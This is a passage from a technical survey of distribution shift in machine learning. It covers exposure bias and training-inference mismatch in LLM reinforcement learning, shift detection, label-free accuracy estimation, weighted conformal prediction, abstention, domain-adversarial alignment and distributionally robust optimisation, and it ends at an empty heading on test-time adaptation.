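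Longer outputs would contain more mistakes even without a shift. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, about half of all 69-step tasks contain at least one mistake. Exposure bias means that accuracy per step also falls when the model's input includes its own output. This is easiest to measure in distillation, where a small student model is trained to match a teacher's probabilities. *DistillLens* (2026) measures the percentage by which the student's divergence from the teacher, on text the student generated, exceeds the divergence expected without exposure bias. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that a similar gap widened with output length in a student that handles images and text. But this gap is a running total, so it would widen even if the extra error per token stayed the same.

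Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to add one word's number to a running total at each turn. They also replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the scoring counted only whether the latest addition was right. Larger models were no less affected by these errors, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

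Text with many mistakes usually continues with more of them, so even a perfect imitator of human text would get worse after seeing errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Lack of training data may therefore not be the main cause of the decline.

Evidence on factual errors is weaker. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced a fact that a model had already generated and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But a false replacement reduced errors about as much as a true one, and the models gave only 2 of the 111 facts correctly when prompted separately. By the paper's strict criterion, which requires the model to give the fact correctly in that separate test, the earlier statement caused only one of the 111 errors. The later text clearly depends on the earlier text, but this doesn't show that early mistakes often cause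 errors on facts the model can otherwise give correctly.

One early remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the human tokens in the training text with the model's own predictions. *SOAR* (2026) says this partly closes the gap. Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling has no expert to relabel the new states. If the model writes "dog" where the author wrote "cat", the author's next word may no longer be right. Distillation avoids this problem because the teacher can give next-token probabilities for any text the student writes. SOAR applies a similar idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It takes states from the model's own output and trains the model to correct them.

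### Two programs, two policies

Reinforcement learning also trains a language model on its own text. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training on the model's own text should remove the shift, but in practice a smaller one returns because an inference engine generates the text and a separate training engine computes the gradients.

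The two engines add numbers in different orders and round each intermediate result, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Many systems also let the inference engine keep generating text with stale parameters while training continues. Both effects make the data off-policy, and the gap between the engines is called training-inference mismatch.

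Let $\mu$ be the policy that generates the text and $\pi$ the one the training engine computes. The gradient should be the average of $R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi$, where $R$ is the score, but the answers come from $\mu$. The exact correction multiplies each answer's gradient by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, which is the product of the ratios for its tokens, like a trajectory's weight in off-policy evaluation. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a product of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004.

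These are extreme cases, because ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. If the logarithms of the ratios were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would have an effective sample size of about 900. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 80.

### Token-level and sequence-level ratios

In 2025, Yao and colleagues proposed a token-level correction that multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by that token's ratio alone, capped at a threshold $C$. The variance is much lower, but the gradient is biased even without the cap, because the ratio corrects for the choice of each token and not for the distribution of the text before it. Jiacai Liu and colleagues responded with a sequence-level correction that uses the product of all the token ratios in an answer and excludes the answer from the gradient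 if that product exceeds $C$.

The two methods can treat the same answer very differently. If $C = 3$ and each of an answer's 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the token-level method leaves every weight at 1.01, while the sequence-level method discards the answer.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve 20–80% of the time. A sound algorithm should get close to 100% on such problems. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Token-level truncation delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Sequence-level masking prevented the collapse and reached 95%, but learned slowly.

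### A change of number format

In the same paper, published in October 2025, Qi and colleagues argue that removing the cause is better. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range and low precision. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and about 1.001 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 has a narrower range, but standard software can rescale the loss to keep small gradients from being rounded to zero.

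Switching both engines to FP16 reduced the sequence-level mismatch by a factor of about 24. Ordinary policy gradients with full importance weights then reached 99% on the test problems and 39% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition where sequence-level masking in BF16 reached 34%. With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost vanished. The change also made training more stable or faster with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two larger models from Alibaba, and with OctoThinker-3B, which is based on Meta's Llama.

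Weighting corrects only the gradient. It still optimises the policy as the training engine computes it, while users get the version that the inference engine runs.

### Where does the mismatch arise?

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) compute a third probability using the training engine with the old parameters. This lets them separate the mismatch caused by numerical differences from that caused by stale parameters. In their experiments, the numerical part stayed roughly constant during training, while the part from stale parameters grew with each update.

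The two sources require different corrections. One option, score centring, subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ under the sampler at each position. This average is zero if the two policies match, and otherwise pushes the model in a direction unrelated to which tokens were good. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps, with either a low-precision sampler or one that kept its initial parameters. The table gives test accuracy, which was 46.5% without mismatch.

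| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token-level truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

With the larger Qwen3-1.7B, importance weighting began to fail at step 11, when its effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. Li and colleagues therefore propose updating the sampler's parameters whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold.

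In mixture-of-experts models, a third mechanism adds to the numerical part. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are chosen. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that differences in this choice between the two engines greatly increase the number of extreme ratios. They also found that the engines' disagreement about a token's log-odds hardly depends on the token's probability, although its effect on the ratio does. If the training engine gives a token ten times the odds that the inference engine does, the ratio is 1.09 when the token's training probability is 0.99 and 9.1 when it is 0.1. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore mainly affects improbable tokens. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, limits the disagreement in log-odds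 instead.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and compared ten treatments. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for six of the treatments.

| Treatment | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
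| Token-level truncation | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Sequence-level masking | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 made almost no difference here, unlike in Qi and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that the uncorrected models still ended up better than before training, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent. Greater precision also doesn't guarantee that both engines use the same subnetworks.

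In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add random noise inside each layer during training, which makes the policy less sensitive to small differences. They then use a single ratio for both sources of mismatch. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score from 35.8% with GRPO to 37.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 66.2% to 67.5% for Qwen3-4B. Token-level masking helped the smaller model slightly but lowered the larger model's average to 65.3%.

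### Can correction match a run without mismatch?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. With a standard inference engine, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.29 to 0.07 after step 280. With VeXact, it rose to 0.53. The two runs differed only in their inference engine, which is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

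In a GRPO experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. With the standard engine, the reward fell to about 0.4 or almost zero, depending on which engine supplied the old probabilities that GRPO uses. The best correction capped the token ratios and rejected answers with a large total mismatch, and its results closely tracked VeXact's. However, the experiment used one small model on mathematics problems. The correction's thresholds are also hard to choose without a mismatch-free run for comparison, and a user who can do such a run doesn't need the correction. In Li and colleagues' experiments with stale parameters, even the best correction left accuracy far below that of on-policy training.

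### Is it an optimisation problem?

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that mismatch results from how training proceeds as well as from rounding error. When they trained Qwen3-4B, mismatch and gradient noise grew together, and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch, even with the same engines and number format. An FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had, although Qi and colleagues' results suggest it should not have.

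They also prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times $T^2$ for answers of length $T$. The bound is quadratic because, much as in imitation learning, differences in the distribution of earlier text accumulate with each token, and the gradient then sums their effects over all tokens. In their runs, average answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, which raises this bound by a factor of 9 to 16. They use this jump as a warning sign and begin halving the learning rate repeatedly after about 1.8 times as many steps as the jump took to appear. This stabilised both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but the factor of 1.8 comes from only three settings tried on each model.

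The VeXact results show that removing mismatch can prevent a collapse without lowering the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the learning rate can also prevent one, even though the source of the mismatch remains. The most plausible explanation is a feedback loop in which mismatch biases the updates, and the updates move the model to parameters where the engines disagree more. Either change would then be enough to break the loop. Li and colleagues' finding that numerical differences stay constant doesn't rule this out, because their runs lasted only 40 steps, which was probably too short for the differences to grow. Running Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B experiment on a mismatch-free engine at the full learning rate would test this explanation. If training still collapsed, the optimisation would be at fault even without mismatch.

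## How can a user tell how far to trust predictions on shifted inputs?

When a hospital's patients change, it often has to keep using its model before it has new diagnoses to check the predictions against. In the meantime, it can test whether the inputs have changed, estimate the model's accuracy on the new inputs, and attach a margin of error to each prediction. These are separate tasks, because the inputs can change a lot while accuracy stays the same, and a doctor can't tell from the average error how wrong the prediction for one patient might be.

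### Detecting a change in the inputs

A two-sample test computes how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if both sets of inputs came from the same distribution. For a single input variable, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 100 input variables, a user can run this test on each and lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.05% to allow for the number of tests.

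A user can also train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in density-ratio estimation, and test it on held-out examples, half from each sample. If there is no shift, it should be right about half the time. It would still reach 60% accuracy or higher by chance about 25% of the time on 20 examples, but only 0.3% of the time on 200.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on two image collections with simulated shifts, such as added noise, rotations and missing images of one class. The best method tested the label probabilities from the user's own classifier instead of the pixels. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 target images and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to separate source from target detected 21% and 67% at the same sample sizes.

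A detected change may be harmless, because these tests don't measure the model's errors. If a model is wrong about 10% of young patients and 10% of old ones, a change in the age mix leaves its error at 10%. Large samples also reveal differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not hurt accuracy. They suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling the target examples that the source-target classifier classifies most confidently. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of target accuracy with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples.

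No test on inputs alone can confirm that $p(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same, because every label could flip without any change in the inputs, as in the earlier example. Tests on the model's outputs have the same limit, because the model computes those outputs from the inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that more unlabelled data don't help, because they only make the estimate of the input distribution more precise.

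### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the target distribution is identifiable only if the target's $p(y\mid x)$ is. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift makes the accuracy identifiable, but the two assumptions can give different answers for the same data.

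For example, suppose 10% of source patients have pneumonia, and that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of the others. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone who coughs misclassifies 10% of patients. In the target population, the share of patients who cough rises from 18% to 50%. Under covariate shift, half of those who cough still don't have pneumonia, so the model now misclassifies about 26% of patients. Under label shift, half of all patients now have pneumonia, and the model still misclassifies 10%.

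If the user assumes covariate shift, they can estimate the target error by averaging the source errors, weighted by the density ratio. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged. But the density ratio is hard to estimate for images, so many methods use the network's confidence instead.

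Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the source error. If the network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 source images, the threshold is set so that 100 of the 1,000 fall below it. If 250 of 1,000 target images also fall below it, the estimated target error is 25%.

The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. Importance weighting here used a density ratio for the network's confidence, not for the whole image. The disagreement method trains two networks and estimates the error as the share of images on which they disagree.

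| Shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 10.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

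All four methods did worst on animals with new subtypes, which have no examples in the source data. Thresholded confidence can also fail under an exact covariate shift with overlap. In Garg and colleagues' simplified model, it overestimates accuracy if the target lacks the inputs that are easiest to classify. Importance weighting would in principle give the correct accuracy in that case, but they found it very sensitive to how they grouped the confidence values.

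More recent methods use other signals. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that two networks may agree more often under a shift even when both are consistently wrong, and adds a broadly trained model as a reference. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the source only as much as needed to match chosen statistics of the target, which limits the variance of the weights. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model on many labelled datasets to predict accuracy from measures of the shift, an approach that relies on new shifts resembling earlier ones. When Garg and colleagues tested a simple regression of this kind on new animal subtypes, its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for thresholded confidence.

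### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$. In the simplest version, the user fits a model $\hat\mu$ to one part of the labelled data and computes its absolute error, $S_i = |y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)|$, on each of the $n$ cases in another part, the calibration data. The prediction set for a new case contains every value within a threshold distance of the model's prediction. The threshold is the $k$th smallest calibration error, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.

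This works because, without a shift, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$ if there are no ties. This holds even for a bad model, although a bad model gives wide sets.

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and its errors on ten calibration patients are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 8.8 rounded up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth-smallest error, which is 9. If the model predicts 140 for a new patient, the set runs from 131 to 149. The probability of coverage is $9/11$, or 82%.

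Now suppose the eight patients with scores 1 to 8 are young, the two with scores 9 and 10 are old, and 80% of target patients are old. If old patients always have larger errors than young ones, the ninth smallest score is the smaller of the two old scores. Another old patient's score falls below it only a third of the time. The prediction set still covers every young patient, so coverage on the target is $0.2 + 0.8/3$, or 47% instead of 80%.

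### Adding the weights

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this with the density ratio. For a new input $x$, their method has four steps:

1. Compute the score $S_i$ and weight $w(x_i)$ of each calibration case, and the weight $w(x)$ of the new input.
2. Divide each weight by the total, $\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)$, to get its share.
3. Add up the calibration shares in order of score, starting with the smallest. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches $1-\alpha$, or infinity if it never does.
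4. Return every value whose score is at most the threshold.

The new case's true score is unknown, so its share of the weight is treated as if it belonged to an infinite score. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, so the user needs to know the ratio only up to a constant.

In the ten-patient example, the weights are 0.25 for young patients and 4 for old ones. If the new patient is old, the total weight is $8 \times 0.25 + 2 \times 4 + 4 = 14$. The young patients' shares add up to $2/14$, or 14%. Adding the share for the score of 9 raises the sum to 43%, and the share for the score of 10 raises it to 71%. The sum never reaches 80%, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible blood pressure.

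This is the right answer, because two old patients are too few to guarantee 80% coverage. Even a threshold at the larger of their scores would cover a third old patient only two thirds of the time, which gives 73% coverage on the target. With 20 calibration patients in the same proportions, the calibration shares would add up to $20/24$, or 83%, which is enough for a finite threshold.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift with overlap and exact weights, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for any model, score and sample size. Suppose someone has all $n+1$ examples but doesn't know which one came from the target. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given example did is proportional to its weight, so the new score is distributed like a random draw from the $n+1$ scores with those probabilities.

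They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and an artificial covariate shift. At a nominal 90%, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was:

| Intervals | Target | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

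Coverage varied more between splits when the weights were used. It varied about as much as it did without a shift when the calibration data were cut to the effective sample size. The estimated weights gave good results in an easy case. There were few inputs, and logistic regression, one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights, had exactly the right form for the ratio. The other classifier, a random forest, gave the same average coverage but sometimes much longer intervals.

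Weighting can't help if the inputs haven't changed. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a language model gets the same questions during calibration and in use, but in use it is also under pressure from other agents' answers. If the question is treated as the input, every weight is 1, so weighted and unweighted coverage are identical.

### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee holds on average over target patients. In a target with 80% old patients, a method could reach 80% coverage overall by covering every young patient but only 75% of old ones.

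The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, whereas a hospital has only one. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that even without a shift, about half of large calibration samples give a threshold that covers too little. The remedy is to aim for slightly higher coverage, with the increase depending on the weights. In his example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target, so its members have weights of about 21. For 95% coverage, the average weight among the 5% of the target population with the largest weights matters most, and here it is 5.2. By this measure, 10,000 calibration cases are equivalent to about 1,900 cases without a shift. An older method that keeps each case with probability proportional to its weight would keep only about 480.

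*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that coverage errors shrink at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ if and only if the mean squared weight is finite, however large the largest weight is.

### When the ratio is estimated

Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Lei and Candès, cited by Pournaderi, showed that the loss is at most $\frac12\mathbb{E}_p|\hat w(x) - w(x)|$. In the two-group example, penalised least squares gave normalised weights of about 0.31 and 3.75 instead of 0.25 and 4, so coverage could fall by at most $\frac12(0.8 \times 0.0625 + 0.2 \times 0.25) = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points.

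Doubly robust versions by Qiu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues also model how the scores depend on the inputs. As in off-policy evaluation, either an accurate model of the scores or accurate weights can make up for errors in the other. However, Pournaderi describes their guarantees as asymptotic, so they don't hold exactly for a given sample size.

Estimated weights can even give more precise coverage than the true weights. Pournaderi's second paper proves this for some simple models of the ratio when the user fits them to the calibration inputs themselves. The reason is probably the same as for kernel mean matching.

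Other recent papers extend the method. *KMM-CP* (2026) estimates the weights by kernel mean matching. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) handles patients who leave a study before the event of interest, provided that the relationship between the inputs and leaving also stays the same. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) lets the error level depend on the new input, which is useful if a doctor can consider only a few diagnoses. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies the best possible prediction sets when the weights are known.

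The standard guarantee also requires a target distribution that doesn't depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that this requirement excludes feedback, such as when a model is used to choose the next experiments. The paper also describes earlier work that covers one step of such feedback.

### Declining to predict

An infinite prediction set amounts to declining to answer. For classifiers, *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that abstaining makes guarantees possible even without overlap between source and target inputs. It assumes that a fixed rule from a known family labels both. Its algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier $h$ on labelled source data. It then searches the family for a classifier that agrees with $h$ on the source data but disagrees with it on many inputs in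 an unlabelled target batch, and rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier is left.

The true rule is in the family and agrees with $h$ on the source data. If $h$ were still wrong on many accepted target inputs, the true rule would meet the search criteria, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The guarantee limits errors on the target and rejections on the source. It can't put a fixed limit on target rejections, because a target far from the source may contain no inputs on which it is safe to predict. But if the density ratio never exceeds $B$, the share of target inputs rejected is at most $B$ times the share of source inputs rejected. With $B = 4$, rejecting 1% of the source means rejecting at most 4% of the target.

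With $n$ examples and a family of VC dimension $d$ (a measure of flexibility, roughly the number of parameters for linear classifiers), errors and rejections shrink as $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of at the faster rate $d/n$, ignoring logarithms. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, that is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the slower rate in general. With the constants in their theorem, the guarantee for these numbers is much weaker, at about 20% errors on the target and 10% rejections on the source. Label noise weakens what can be guaranteed further. If the best classifier in the family is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections stay below the order of 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections may fall mostly on one group of people, in which case collecting more varied training data is better.

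Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the whole target sample instead of individual inputs. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have low target error with high probability, whatever the target distribution is. The learner must also accept with high probability when the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. It may therefore reject whenever the distributions differ, even if the shift is harmless.

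One of their methods compares the averages of products of up to $k$ inputs between source and target, and rejects if any differ noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the source labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, a polynomial close to the true rule on the source is also close to it on the target.

This avoids estimating a density ratio, but it can take a lot of computation. For linear classifiers with $d$ normally distributed inputs and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the best running time they give is about $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ without label noise and $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ with it. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponents are 2.3 and 100, ignoring constants. For some families, the time must grow exponentially with $d$, although ordinary learning takes only about $2^{\sqrt d}$. *Learning Neural Networks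 with Distribution Shift* (2025) has since given polynomial-time algorithms for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, and these require conditions only on the source distribution.

When labels are noisy or change between source and target, the error bound also includes a multiple of $\lambda$, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this term. If every label flips while the inputs stay the same, the learner must still accept the sample with high probability, but $\lambda$ is then 1, so the bound is uninformative.

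## What methods are used instead of weighting?

Importance weighting requires a density ratio, which is hard to estimate when there are many input variables, and the effect of weighting fades in networks that fit all their training data. The main alternatives make the source and target data similar in the model's representation, train the model to perform well under the worst shift within some limit, or adjust a trained model once target inputs arrive.

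### Feature alignment

If a network's features have the same distribution in the source and the target, a classifier that works on the source features might also work on the target. The usual justification is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier $f$ in a family,

$$R_q(f) \le R_p(f) + D + \lambda,$$

where $R_p$ and $R_q$ are the source and target error. $D$ is the distance between the two input distributions, defined as the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and on the target. As before, $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the family achieves.

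To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. If $f$ is wrong about a target input, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_q(f)$ is at most $R_q(f^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most $D$ higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. On the source, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most $R_p(f) + R_p(f^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

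The bound doesn't assume covariate shift or overlap, and $D$ can be estimated without labels. $D$ equals 1 minus the sum of the best source-versus-target classifier's error rates on the two samples. In the earlier example, where 20% of source patients and 80% of target patients are old, the best classifier assigns old patients to the target and misclassifies 20% of each sample, so $D = 0.6$. For the model with 8% source error, the bound is therefore at least 68%, while the true target error is 17%. The bound is more useful for designing methods than for estimating target error.

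Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), from 2016, try to reduce the first two terms together. A feature extractor $g$ feeds both a label classifier $h$ and a discriminator $c$, which predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. Training solves

$$\min_{g,h}\,\max_c\;\; \hat R_p(h\circ g) - \mu\,L(c\circ g),$$

where $L$ is the discriminator's loss and $\mu$ sets the strength of the alignment. The discriminator learns to separate the samples, while the feature extractor learns features that make this difficult. In practice, the software reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it to the feature extractor. A simpler method, CORAL, penalises differences between the means and covariances of the source and target features.

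Alignment works if the relation between features and label is the same in both distributions. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses this condition to explain why DANN succeeds on handwritten digits with new backgrounds. The digit's shape is the only useful signal that both sets of images share, so aligning the features also aligns the labels.

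### Perfect alignment, useless predictions

The objective does not control $\lambda$, and changing the features can increase it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single input. Source inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 0, with label 1 above $-0.5$. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between $-0.5$ and 1.5 makes no errors on either domain, so $\lambda = 0$.

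A feature extractor that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones aligns the two distributions perfectly, making both uniform between 0 and 1. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target, so the source and target errors of any classifier using these features add up to 100%. A classifier with zero source error is wrong about every target input. A single labelling rule fitted the original inputs in both domains, so the starting problem was a covariate shift without overlap, and alignment turned it into a Y|X shift.

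Alignment also causes errors when the proportions of the labels differ. Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill. With perfectly aligned features, a model flags the same share of patients in both groups, so its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker but more general bound, which also covers imperfect alignment. This is a problem even under covariate shift, because covariate shift usually changes the label proportions too.

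When DANN was trained on three collections of digits with different label proportions, target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. A user without target labels would not see the decline. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that $\lambda$ grows in practice. It was much higher for DANN's features than for those of an ordinary pretrained network. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives a case where alignment does worse than random guessing, even though plain training on the source would have generalised.

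### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest loss over a set of possible target distributions, so it needs no target data. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, keep $p(y\mid x)$ fixed and consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source. This is the same as allowing any density ratio up to $1/\alpha$. If $r(x)$ is the model's expected loss at input $x$, the objective is

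$$\min_f\;\max_{q(x)\,\le\,p(x)/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] \;=\; \min_{f,\,\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\max(r(x)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, $\eta$. Its minimum over $\eta$ is the average loss on the share $\alpha$ of inputs where the model does worst. In the age example, the model is wrong about 20% of old patients and 5% of young ones. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the worst quarter of the source consists of all the old patients, who make up 20% of the source, and enough young patients to make up the other 5%. The error rate in this quarter is 17%. The actual target has the same error rate because it is the hardest target with no weight above 4.

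Many DRO methods reweight individual examples instead of inputs, which makes them too pessimistic when labels are noisy. The same model is wrong for 8% of source patients, so giving all its mistakes a weight of 4 produces a worst case of 32%, which no change in the age mix could cause. To avoid this pessimism, Duchi and colleagues have to estimate $r(x)$, although each input usually appears only once. They assume that $r(x)$ varies smoothly, but estimating it still takes a lot of data. In one version of their guarantee, the estimation error shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ with $d$ input variables, so halving it with ten variables takes about 2,000 times as much data. Their experiments on text similarity, wine quality and reoffending went better than this rate would suggest.

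The method fails if an unrecorded variable affects the label. For example, if income is missing from data used to predict reoffending from the type of crime, the relation between crime type and reoffending probably differs between groups. Like weighting, the method helps little when the model is well specified.

If the groups are known, a simpler version called group DRO minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it with patients grouped by which medical tests they had, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it with a language model's training problems grouped by difficulty. But like fixed weights, group DRO needs strong regularisation in networks that can fit all their training data, according to earlier work cited in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*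 (2026).

### A classifier that becomes unsure

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, assume the worst about the labels instead of the inputs. Their target distribution is known, but $p(y\mid x)$ could be anything that matches certain averages in the source data, such as the average of each input among positive cases. The classifier minimises the logarithmic loss on the target under the least favourable of these possibilities. The solution is

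$$\hat p(y\mid x) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{w(x)}\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ lists the quantities whose averages must match and $\theta$ holds the fitted parameters.

This method still requires the density ratio, but uses it to reduce the model's confidence rather than to multiply the loss. With two labels, the log-odds are divided by $w(x)$. Log-odds of 3 give a probability of 95% where the weight is 1, 68% where it is 4, and 50% where the source has no data. The source and target therefore don't need to overlap, and errors in large weights do little harm. If the true weight is 100 and the estimate is 200, the probability changes only from 50.7% to 50.4%.

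The robust classifier was tested on four datasets with artificially biased source samples, using a loss on which always predicting 50% scores 1. Its loss was below 1 on all four. Logistic regression, with or without importance weights, had a loss significantly above 1 on three of them, even with heavy regularisation. On the fourth, which concerned nursery school applications, the relation in the source also held in the target, and the robust classifier was too cautious and did worse than both versions of logistic regression.

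### Adapting at test time

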